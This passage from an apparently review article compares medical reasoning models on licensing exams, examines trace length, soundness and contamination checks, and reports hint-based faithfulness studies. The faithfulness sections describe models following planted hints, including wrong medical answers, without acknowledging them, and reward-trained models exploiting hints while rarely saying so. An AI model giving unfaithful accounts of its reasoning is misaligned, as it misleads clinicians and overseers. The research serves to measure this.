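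Raising the score from 88% to 92% adds about 51 correct answers at about 90 cents each. Raising it from 92% to 96% adds about 51 more at about $9 each, or $450 in total. Most of that $450 pays for voting, since a single pass with o1-preview cost roughly $100 and scored about 95%. The other four passes added $400 for perhaps nine more correct answers.

At 39 cents a question, even the most expensive option would be cheap for a single difficult case. But part of the difference between two published benchmark scores may come from a difference in budget.

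### Reasoning models and their ordinary siblings

Another way to isolate the effect of reasoning training is to compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same developer. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 600 questions of the 2021 Chinese licensing exam. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 pro and o3-mini, scored 75.0% and 75.8%, and GPT-4o scored 75.3%, so reasoning training made little difference to OpenAI's scores here. DeepSeek-R1 answered 573 questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, answered 558. R1 declined to answer three questions, all on obstetrics and gynecology. Its lead is 2.5 percentage points if those count as wrong and 3.0 if they are excluded.

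The single-answer part of the French test *MediQAl* allows three such comparisons on 4,343 questions. The table lists them with the Chinese and MedQA results. Its last column gives the share of the ordinary model's errors that the gain would remove, because a 3-point gain is a bigger improvement when the ordinary model is only 7 points short of a perfect score.

| Exam | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Gain in points | Errors removed |
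|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4o, 84.4% | o1-preview, 94.9% | 10.5 | 67% |
| Chinese licensing exam | GPT-4o, 75.3% | o1 pro, 75.0% | −0.3 | None |
| Chinese licensing exam | DeepSeek-V3, 93.0% | DeepSeek-R1, 95.5% | 2.5 | 36% |
| MediQAl | GPT-4o, 61.0% | o3, 73.2% | 12.2 | 31% |
| MediQAl | DeepSeek-V3, 63.3% | DeepSeek-R1, 67.0% | 3.7 | 10% |
| MediQAl | Llama 3.3 70B, 43.4% | Llama 70B trained on R1's output, 47.3% | 3.9 | 7% |

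The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. The version of o3 is eight months newer than the version of GPT-4o it is compared with, o3-mini is a smaller model, and OpenAI has not said how its reasoning models relate to GPT-4o. R1 went through long additional training that could have added factual knowledge as well as changed how it reasons.

The measured benefit of a reasoning model also depends on the prompts. *MediQAl* used step-by-step prompts for every model, including those not trained to reason, so its comparisons show what reasoning training adds beyond prompting. Going by the scores in *O1 Replication Journey*, asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought closed about a third of its gap to o1-preview on MedQA.

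### Missing knowledge and the wrong language

Reasoning removed two thirds of GPT-4o's errors on MedQA but none on the Chinese exam. The overlap between the models' mistakes may help explain the difference. o1 pro got 150 of the 600 Chinese questions wrong, and by the agreement counts that Wang and colleagues report, GPT-4o got 118 of the same 150 wrong. R1 answered 129 of the 150 correctly, so most of them could be answered, but longer reasoning did not lead o1 pro to the answers.

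Some of those answers probably depend on local knowledge. R1's traces often mention textbooks from the People's Medical Publishing House, which the examiners treat as authoritative on disputed points. About 8.5% of the questions concern tuberculosis, which is roughly 13 times as common in China as in the United States. A model cannot deduce from general medicine which of two reasonable treatments a particular textbook recommends.

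The language of the questions also affects the score. When Wang and colleagues translated the questions from Chinese into English, GPT-4o's score rose from 75.3% to 83.5%, or 49 questions. It evidently had some of the knowledge but failed to use it in Chinese. They did not run o1 pro on the translation, so we don't know whether its reasoning would have given it an advantage in English. On the Japanese licensing exam, taken in Japanese, o1-preview with a minimal prompt scored 95.6% and GPT-4o scored 92.7%, but with only 275 questions that gap could be due to chance.

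Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that a licensing exam is a basic test and ordinary models already reason well enough for it. In support, they point out that R1 beat V3 by about 3 points on both patient cases and plain factual questions.

### Recall questions and reasoning questions

If reasoning training improves reasoning, it should help most on questions that take several steps. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on expert-labeled questions, then used it to sort 12,609 questions from commonly used test sets into "knowledge-heavy" ones, which mainly need a fact, and "reasoning-heavy" ones. The model classified only 32.8% as reasoning-heavy. The share was 65.4% in MedQA and 8.5% in MedMCQA.

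That fits o1-preview's results. With a minimal prompt, it made 67% fewer errors than GPT-4o on MedQA but only about 21% fewer on MedMCQA, where most questions test factual recall.

The labels are rough, however. The sorting model matched the expert labels on 81 of 100 test questions, and a second medical expert matched them on 79. A rule based only on word count got 72% right, so the "reasoning-heavy" label partly reflects question length.

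*MediQAl* also labels questions as reasoning or recall. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and a manual check of 858 questions found 8.4% of them plainly wrong. Averaged over three pairs of models, the reasoning model scored 10.7 points higher than its non-reasoning counterpart on reasoning questions and 4.0 points higher on recall questions. R1's gains over V3 were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The Llama model trained on R1's output gained 10.9 points on reasoning questions and lost half a point on recall. Of the three pairs, this one shows the effect of step-by-step reasoning most clearly, because the model learned R1's way of working and apparently few new facts.

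Thapa and colleagues found the same pattern with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. It beat GPT-4o by 10.4 points on reasoning-heavy questions and 4.0 on knowledge-heavy ones. But the two groups of questions also differ in difficulty. MedXpertQA, a very hard set on which GPT-4o gets about a quarter right, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions and 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. Within MedQA, the gains are 5.2 and 3.7 points, a much smaller difference.

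The same problem affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that models are consistently worse at reasoning than at recall. GPT-4o scores 58.5% on reasoning-heavy questions and 73.0% on knowledge-heavy ones. Recalculated from the paper's figures without MedXpertQA, those scores are about 81% and 78%. So there is fairly good evidence that reasoning training helps more on multi-step questions, but the finding that models do worse on such questions depends heavily on one hard dataset.

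### Training one model with and without traces

Experiments on a single open model avoid most of the problems with sibling pairs. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model. It scored 61.5% on MedQA when answering directly and 64.5% with a chain-of-thought prompt. They then collected medical questions that Qwen2.5 got wrong, had DeepSeek-R1 solve them, and kept the reasoning traces that ended in the right answer. The model scored 71.0% after training on 1,000 of these traces and 75.8% after training on all 23,000. The 32-billion-parameter version gained nothing from the prompt (75.3% without, 74.9% with) but rose to 83.5% after training on 1,000 traces.

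Some of the training questions came from MedQA's training set, so part of the gain may come from learning the style of the exam. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model's score also rose from 60.4% to 73.7% on MedBullets, which was not in the training data.

The experiment still leaves open whether the traces did the work or just the extra questions and answers. Thapa and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,000 questions, once with R1's traces and once with the answers alone. These are its average scores over all their test sets:

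| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44.4% |
| Most common of 64 sampled answers | 46.0% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 51.6% |
| Trained on questions and answers only | 47.8% |
| Trained on questions, R1's traces and answers | 56.1% |

These results come about as close as published work does to separating the effects of prompting, training and computation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 7.2 points, training on reasoning traces added 11.7, and voting across 64 answers added 1.6. Most of the gain from training disappeared when the traces were removed.

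Including the traces made little difference with two other collections, whose traces came from GPT-4o and were much shorter. Scores were 51.9% with traces and 50.7% without for one collection, and 50.4% with and 51.6% without for the other. The benefit from R1's traces may come from their length, their quality, or the harder questions that Huang and colleagues picked.

The chain-of-thought prompt raised Llama's accuracy by 8.5 points on knowledge-heavy questions but by only 4.7 on reasoning-heavy ones, which doesn't fit the pattern in the previous section. Writing about a topic first may help a small model recall facts that it can't produce straight away.

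Reinforcement learning helps a model recover from a wrong first guess, an ability that is surely useful in a clinic but barely shows in a standard MedQA score. Thapa and colleagues started the model's reply with a wrong answer and a note of doubt, such as "I think the answer is A, but I am not sure", and let the model continue. A version of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a Chinese medical model, that had only learned to imitate reasoning traces fell from 51.9% to 32.6%. The version with added reinforcement learning fell from 52.9% to 45.2%, so a one-point gap on the normal test grew to almost 13 points. o4-mini's score hardly changed.

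### How long the reasoning should be

More reasoning stops helping fairly soon. Huang and colleagues varied the number of tokens their models could use for reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose up to about 4,000 tokens, then leveled off or fell. They also tried a method that had worked in mathematics, inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning so that it would continue. On medical questions this brought almost no improvement and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

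One of their examples is a MedQA question about which artery stops a girl's kidneys, fused at the lower end, from rising to their normal position. The model first correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery. When forced to reason further, it generated a false statement about the anatomy and switched to a wrong answer. In another case, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 1,000 traces lacked one fact, that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. It wrote the longest reasoning of the three models and still got the answer wrong, while the two that had the fact needed only a short trace.

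Huang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is knowledge. A model doing algebra can check each line against the one before, so more checking finds more errors. But if a model has learned something false about an artery, rereading the claim doesn't reveal the mistake. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The 4,000-token limit may therefore not carry over to larger models, though the argument about missing facts should.

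Better training can also make reasoning shorter. When Thapa and colleagues added reinforcement learning to a Llama model already trained on R1's traces, its average accuracy rose from 56.1% to as much as 58.8%, and models trained this way tended to write less. Very long traces can also lower a score by exceeding the token limit. In *MediQAl*, the open reasoning models had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and some reached it before giving an answer.

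Running a question several times in parallel has improved accuracy more reliably than making one reasoning trace longer. Voting among the answers helped o1-preview on every group of exams. *RAR²* (2025), which combines reasoning with a search for relevant documents, reports that accuracy on MedQA and MedBullets tends to rise with the number of reasoning samples. Voting can cancel out random slips, but it can't correct a false belief that appears in most of the runs.

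### When extra steps help

Step-by-step reasoning suits exam questions because a vignette is short and contains what the solver needs. Hospital records are long, fragmented and full of irrelevant material. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks with real clinical text in nine languages, and found that a chain of thought makes the output easier to interpret but can make it less reliable. A plausible guess is that each extra step gives the model another chance to misread a long record.

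Solved examples also have a different effect on clinical text. In *BRIDGE* (2025), another large test of this kind, five randomly chosen examples improved results considerably, whereas five random examples lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA. Clinical tasks often have their own rules about what counts as an answer, and examples may convey those rules. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions doesn't need examples to learn the format.

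The size of the benefit is hard to estimate across the field. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) criticize most studies for testing one method at a time, each on its own benchmarks and settings. They tested a range of medical reasoning models under the same conditions and found that even advanced models showed a wide gap between their performance on exams and on decisions based on real hospital data.

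These experiments suggest that extra reasoning steps help when a model already knows the relevant facts and has to combine them to answer the question. Many MedQA questions are of this kind, which is why reasoning models scored so well on them. Extra steps help little when the model lacks a fact or the answer depends on a local textbook rule, and they can make answers worse on long clinical records.

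Even on MedQA, models may no longer need to reason at length when answering. o1-preview needed hidden reasoning to reach about 95%, but in tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did as well without extended thinking. A score of 95% is therefore no longer a sign that a model worked through the cases at length, though these two may still have written a few steps in their visible answers, and their training probably included a good deal of reasoning.

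## Whether the written reasoning is sound and explains the answer

Scoring programs don't check the reasoning trace, so a high score doesn't show whether the trace is medically sound or faithful. A trace is sound if its steps are true, fit together and cover what matters, and it is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* adopts the definition of Jacovi and Goldberg, who separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is whether or not it is faithful.

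The woman on lithium from the invented exam question shows how the two come apart. The correct answer was B, hydrochlorothiazide. Here are two traces that end on it:

> Trace 1: Her tremor and unsteady walk suggest lithium toxicity. Thiazides make the kidneys retain lithium. Answer: B.
>
> Trace 2: Thiazides make the kidneys clear lithium faster. Her lithium level has fallen, and the tremor is a withdrawal symptom. Answer: B.

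Suppose the prompt for trace 1 included a colleague's note saying "I think it's B", and the model would have chosen amlodipine without the note. Trace 1 is then sound but unfaithful. If the false belief about thiazides really did lead the model to B in trace 2, that trace is faithful but unsound. Both traces earn the point, but a doctor who read them would catch the mistake in trace 2 and find nothing wrong with trace 1.

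### A physician reads DeepSeek-R1's traces

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions, and it got 93 right. They broke the reasoning behind the seven wrong answers into separate decisions about diagnosis and treatment, and one physician on the team compared those decisions with good medical practice.

Most of the seven traces start well and go wrong late. In one, about a man whose leg has lost its blood supply, the reasoning is right about the problem, the likely source of the clot and the urgency, but it ends with surgery and omits the heparin that should come first. In another, the reasoning correctly arrives at porphyria cutanea tarda, a blistering skin disease, but rules out the standard treatment, drawing blood, because the patient's iron stores are normal.

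In one error of a different kind, the written reasoning about a three-week-old baby vomiting bile reached the correct option, A, but the model then answered B. This happened once in 100 questions, but it shows that the scored answer can contradict the reasoning.

Moëll and colleagues found the reasoning behind the correct answers sound overall, but they do not report how many correct answers rested on a false step. That count would be more useful for interpreting the exam score than the seven errors are. Their error labels are also questionable. They label the case of the vomiting baby "anchoring bias" (sticking to a first impression), although they also say that the trace reached the right diagnosis. For another case, they list a blood clot as the correct answer in one table but warn of a missed vasculitis in a different passage. They recommend that future studies use at least three independent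 clinicians.

They also propose treating long traces as a warning sign. Wrong answers had traces averaging 8,118 characters, against 3,648 for right ones (P = 0.032), and they suggest 5,000 characters as a practical threshold. The comparison includes only seven wrong answers. Based on the mean and spread they report, roughly 20 of the 93 right answers probably also had traces over 5,000 characters, so most answers the rule flagged would be correct.

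### Checking each step automatically

Reading traces by hand is slow, so Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built a program to do it. Their test set, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 patient cases taken from case reports published after July 2024. The program runs on GPT-4o and works in three stages:

1. It sorts each step of a model's reasoning into one of four types: restating the case, repeating an earlier conclusion, irrelevant, or real reasoning. Only real reasoning counts.
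2. For each step that counts, it writes search terms, summarizes the top three web pages and decides whether the step agrees with them. Factuality is the share of these steps that pass.
3. It splits the discussion in the original case report into steps and looks for each one in the model's reasoning. Completeness is the share it finds.

These are the results for diagnosis when the models had all the test results:

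| Text scored | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, explanation | 94.9% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, explanation | 98.2% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, explanation | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning trace | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, explanation | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Baichuan-M1, explanation | 96.8% | 75.1% |

Qiu and colleagues report that nearly 90% of steps were correct overall and conclude that the models often leave out critical steps. Even if 95% of steps were correct, an eight-step explanation would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one false step, assuming errors are independent (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34).

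The number of missing steps depends partly on which text the program read. Only R1 gave Qiu and colleagues a separate trace, so most of the scores come from summaries they asked the models to write. More than half of the steps missing from R1's explanation were in its trace. The reference steps also come from a journal discussion written after the diagnosis was known, and a model can reach the same diagnosis through different steps.

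Four people checked samples of 100 cases for each kind of judgment and found the program right 98% of the time on sorting, 99% on factuality and 90% on completeness. So the judgments seem accurate for what they cover, but checking steps one by one can miss a contradiction between them. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, a study of how models classify patients from their records, had people look for such contradictions by hand. In one example, a model concluded that a patient who was never intubated had received only invasive ventilation, which requires intubation.

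Factual steps can also lead to a poor conclusion. In treatment planning, at least 94% of the steps were factual, but no model's plan matched the real one in more than 31% of cases. Some of the plans that didn't match may have been reasonable, since one disease can have several treatments. Factuality also depends on how much the model knows about the patient. When the models could request test results only once before making a diagnosis, the share of factual steps fell to between 83% and 87% for o3-mini, Gemini and R1. Exam vignettes supply the results, so traces written for them probably look sounder than traces for a patient whose tests are incomplete.

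None of this shows whether thinking at length improves a model's written reasoning, as opposed to its answer. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, plan to test this by running six models with and without extended thinking and scoring what the models write on 13 aspects of clinical reasoning. They say their scale measures the quality of the written reasoning, not its faithfulness. They expect results in winter 2027.

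### Similarity to a reference explanation

MedMCQA comes with written explanations for its answers. Zou and colleagues, who found o1 slightly more accurate than R1 on its ophthalmology questions, also measured how closely the models' explanations resembled these. They used five automatic scores, which Srinivasan and colleagues define in their earlier study:

| Score | What it compares | Best result |
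|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order | o3-mini, 0.151 |
| METEOR | Shared words, including synonyms and words with the same stem | o1, 0.232 |
| BERTScore | Numerical representations of the words, taken from a language model | DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, 0.673 |
| BARTScore | How well a language model can predict each text from the other | DeepSeek-R1, −4.105 |
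| AlignScore | Agreement in meaning and sentence structure | o3-mini, 0.181 |

ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of a model's text matches a reference. L is the number of words in the longest series that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision P is L divided by the number of words in the model's text, recall R is L divided by the number of words in the reference, and the usual score is 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the reference is "Thiazides reduce lithium excretion". The sentence "Thiazides increase lithium excretion" is false and dangerous, but it shares three of four words with the reference and scores 0.75. "Hydrochlorothiazide makes the kidneys retain lithium" is correct but shares only "lithium", so it scores 0.20.

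The other scores handle synonyms better, but they still measure similarity to a single reference text. *Faithful Explanation Regeneration via Cauchy–Schwarz Mixture Information Bottleneck* notes that valid explanations can differ widely in wording and structure. In Zou and colleagues' results, o3-mini led or tied for the lead on three of the five scores, although both o1 and R1 were more accurate. Its style may have helped, since two ophthalmologists who read the responses found those from o1 and o3-mini concise and those from R1 and Gemini more detailed. The scores are weak evidence that the reasoning is sound and no evidence that it is faithful, because the reference was written without any knowledge of how the model reached its answer.

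### Testing faithfulness with a hint

Nobody can read a model's reasons directly from its billions of parameters, so researchers change the prompt and watch what happens. The standard test goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion or a line that looks like a leaked answer key.
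3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. There the hint very probably changed the answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases in that study and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The Anthropic team also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer, as much of R1's training did, does little to encourage a model to report how it reached that answer.

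Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions from MMLU and a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

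The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a method that relied largely on keywords put the rate at 97.3%, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint put it at 53.9%. The traces evidently tended to mention the professor and then argue as if the opinion had made no difference. By the second method, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and highest, at 79.4%, when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. A doctor is far more likely to type in a colleague's opinion than a stolen key, so the traces acknowledged the kind of hint more likely in medicine less often.

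By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its final answers.

### Hints on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested newer commercial models on 100 MedQA items with a blunt hint such as "The correct answer is option B". These are the results when the hint was wrong:

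| Model | Accuracy without hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The models may have followed the hint partly because developers train them to follow instructions and the hint stated the answer as a fact. That doesn't justify an explanation that presents the wrong option as a medical conclusion. Claude mentioned the hint far more often than the other models but followed it about as often. Afolabi and colleagues judged the explanations that users see, so the hidden traces may have mentioned the hint more often.

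Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint. The open reasoning model QwQ-32B acknowledged the hints most often, up to 84% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 20% to 30% of the time. They left OpenAI's o4-mini-high out of this comparison because it often gave no explicit reasoning.

Afolabi and colleagues also ran a test without hints. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the vignette that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, and they took this as a sign that many steps were rationalizations. This is weak evidence, because a vignette usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could lose one and still get the answer right. They also report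 that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, yet accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The apparent benefit comes from comparing rates on very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5, for example, had only eight wrong answers that a removal could correct.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also criticizes the hint test, arguing from experiments on small models that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option B first and find a genuine argument for it. The trace would then report the argument that settled the answer and omit only what prompted it. This is a fair objection to treating 25% as the share of honest reasoning, but it is weak for the wrong medical hints, where there was rarely a good argument to find. A high rate of acknowledging hints is also weak evidence of honest reasoning,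 because a trace can acknowledge a hint and still misreport everything else.

### Whether a visible trace makes a model transparent

Moëll and colleagues see visible reasoning as a way to address the common complaint that nobody can tell how a model reaches its answers, the "black box" problem. In the case of the vomiting baby, R1's answer alone would have misled a doctor, but the doctor could have found the right diagnosis in the trace. Moëll and colleagues think healthcare workers should start experimenting with such models now, with a human responsible for every decision. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, goes further and treats insight into a model's reasoning as equivalent to explainable AI. It says this transparency should help clinicians resolve disagreements with a model and trust it more.

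Critics reply that trusting a trace is dangerous if it is convincing but unfaithful. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* warns that a model's rationale can be fluent yet unfaithful, and that this matters most when a clinician must decide whether to act on a suggestion, such as one about insulin. Readers without medical training are especially at risk of being misled. Afolabi and colleagues showed five physicians and ten laypeople three models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

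The claim also applies only to models that show their traces. Users of o1 see only a summary, so they can't check whether it matches the hidden trace, let alone whether the trace matches what produced the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) quotes Google's description of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as a model "trained to generate the 'thinking process'" behind its response. Training a model to write this text doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate.

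The case for visible reasoning is strongest when a doctor treats the trace as a list of claims to check. A false statement about heparin is easier to spot in a trace than when the model gives only an answer letter, whether or not the trace is faithful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* similarly says that explanations can help physicians verify a diagnosis, though it calls the effect of different formats unclear. The case is much weaker when the doctor relies on the trace to learn why the model chose its answer. If a colleague's mistaken suggestion has swayed the model, the doctor may see a coherent medical argument for the same mistake and take it for a second opinion.

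## Contamination: whether the models had seen the questions

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If that data included an exam question with its explanation, the model may reproduce both from memory, and a reader could not tell this from the score or the reasoning trace. The table uses the invented item about the woman on lithium to show different degrees of contamination.

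| What the training data contained | How it would help |
|---|---|
| The exact item with its key | The model can recall "hydrochlorothiazide" without using any medicine |
| The exact item without its key | The wording is familiar, but the model still has to find the answer |
| A paraphrase, such as a 58-year-old man on the same two drugs | The model only has to match the pattern |
| A discussion of the item, such as a student's post on why B is right | The model can recall the argument as well as the answer |
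| Other items from the same dataset | The model learns the style and favorite topics, and may meet a near-twin |

Training on a textbook passage explaining that thiazides make the kidneys retain lithium is not contamination, because exams are supposed to reward that kind of study. Paraphrased exam questions are harder to classify. A diligent student will also have met the lithium interaction in practice questions but then sits an exam with new ones, whereas a model trained on a question bank may be tested on questions from the same bank.

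Training on a dataset's own training items is normal in machine learning, but it changes what the test score shows. Google fine-tuned its medical model Med-PaLM 2 on 10,178 MedQA training items and about 183,000 from MedMCQA, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023). Med-PaLM 2's best MedQA score, 86.5%, came from a version fine-tuned on MedQA alone. MedQA's questions were split at random, so near-identical ones may appear in both the training and test sets. Nananukul and Kejriwal found ten pairs of items with identical question text even in the small MedBullets set.

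### Why MedQA is exposed

Jin and colleagues published MedQA in September 2020, using questions that anyone could read online. The questions stayed online, and Liu and colleagues, who tested o1 on MedQA in 2025, traced every question the model got wrong to Medbullets, AMBOSS or Lecturio. Copies of the dataset are also on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. Anyone who gathered web text for training after 2020 could therefore have collected the same question from several places.

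Some of these copies would help a model more than others. A copy of the dataset file includes the correct letter for each answer. The original website lists the options in a different order from MedQA, so a model that had memorized "the answer is C" from the website would often choose the wrong letter. It would need to have memorized the text of the answer.

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Google did this for Med-PaLM 2's base model. It counted a question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in a training document. It ignored the answer options, because websites format and order them differently.

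| Question set | Overlapping items | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 | 91.7% | 85.3% |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 48 of 100 | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| MMLU college medicine | 47 of 173 | 91.5% | 78.6% |

Only the MedMCQA difference is statistically significant. It is 4.6 points on 21% of the items, so it adds about 1 point to the total score. On MedQA, the model got 11 of the 12 overlapping items right. Even if all 11 answers came from memory, they would add only 0.9 points to the score.

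But the count for MedQA depends heavily on the rule. MedMCQA questions are often a single line, while MedQA vignettes are long, so one edited sentence can break up a run of 512 matching characters. When Google lowered the threshold to 120 characters, the overlap on MedQA rose from 0.9% to 11.15%, or about 142 items. The differences in accuracy stayed similar.

A match proves that the question was in the training data, but not that the answer was there too or that the model memorized either. Google could not reliably identify the documents that also gave the answer. The absence of a match rules out long verbatim copies but not paraphrases. Outsiders can't run this check on o1 or its successors because the companies don't publish the training text.

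Researchers who fine-tune their own models can at least check the data they add. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* (2026) compared 30,058 medical reasoning examples with the questions in ten public test sets and removed 4,015 (13.4%), mostly from a collection of USMLE reasoning chains. Only 188 were exact matches, and the others shared at least one run of 13 words with a test question. Some of those are probably false alarms, since the stock phrase "Which of the following is the most likely cause of this patient's symptoms" is exactly 13 words long. But the exact matches show that test questions get into medical reasoning training data. Cleaning the fine-tuning data also doesn't address any test questions in the base model's earlier training data.

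### Asking the model to finish the question

The next method needs no access to the training data. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) introduced a version called MELD (memorization effects Levenshtein detector), which works like this:

1. Cut a test question in half and give the model the first part.
2. Ask it to write the rest.
3. Compare its text with the real second half by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

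A model that had never seen the item might well predict from the first sentence, about the woman with bipolar disorder and a tremor, that she takes lithium, but it would be very unlikely to predict that she has taken the same dose for eight years and that another doctor prescribed a new drug two weeks ago. A near-exact match is therefore strong evidence that the model memorized the item. A poor match is weak evidence that the item was absent from the training data, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

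GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a well-known reading-comprehension dataset, with 99% overlap in 17% of attempts. Its overlap never reached 50% on either of two sets of official USMLE practice material. Part of that material was behind a paywall, so the result doesn't apply to MedQA, whose questions were free to read.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, ran the same test on newer models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The OpenAI models' completions had a median similarity to the real text of 20% to 25%. DeepSeek-R1 and two other open models, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, scored much higher. Some open models reproduced questions from MMLU and its harder variant, MMLU-Pro, with over 95% of characters correct. Shao and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI models carry the lowest risk of contamination. That may be true,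 but a company can also train its models not to recite text, which would lower the similarity without removing their knowledge of the questions.

Researchers can better judge how much a completion test misses when they know what a model has seen. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) fine-tuned models on medical question sets, then removed answer options and asked the models to restore them. The models restored only 14% to 21% of the options, although all the questions had been in their training data. A test like this would therefore miss most of the questions a model had seen.

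Nananukul and Kejriwal tried two such tests on twelve models in 2026. In one, they gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked for the exact continuation, with and without naming the dataset. If a model had memorized the dataset, the name should have helped. The average similarity to the original text was almost the same, at 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without. Only 10 of the 2,160 completions with the name were nearly verbatim, and the stock 13-word phrase could account for some of those.

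In the other test, the models saw only the answer options and had to reconstruct the question. The best one, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, as judged by a language model. On average, the twelve models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they could not. This difference looks like an advantage from memory, which is also the tentative interpretation in the paper's main text.

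The appendix makes contamination much less likely. The answer options may be enough to reconstruct a question. From a list of four blood pressure drugs, for example, a model could guess that the question is about a side effect or an interaction. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model inspect 120 successful reconstructions. It classified 107 as following from the options and standard textbook knowledge, and found no distinctive detail from an original question in any of the 120. When they compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, P = 0.43). The 7.4-point gap therefore seems to arise because some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

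### Statistical signs of familiarity

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. An unseen vignette contains arbitrary details, such as the "eight" in "eight years", that should get low probabilities. If the model has memorized the text, even these get high ones. A test called Min-K% Prob therefore looks only at the least likely tokens:

score = average of log p(token | preceding text) over the K% of tokens with the lowest probability

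A high score suggests that the model has seen the text, but formulaic writing such as exam vignettes also scores high. A low score makes it unlikely that the model memorized the text verbatim, but doesn't show whether it has seen paraphrases.

A stronger test uses the order of the questions. The order in a dataset file is arbitrary, so if a model was not trained on the file, the published order should be no more likely than any other to get the highest probability. If the published order gets a higher probability than all of 99 random orders, which would happen by chance only one time in 100, that is good evidence that the file was in the training data. The test doesn't show which answers the model memorized, and a negative result doesn't rule out that the model was trained on the questions from the original websites. Both tests require token probabilities, so Nananukul and Kejriwal could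 not run tests of this kind on the closed models they studied, which don't provide them.
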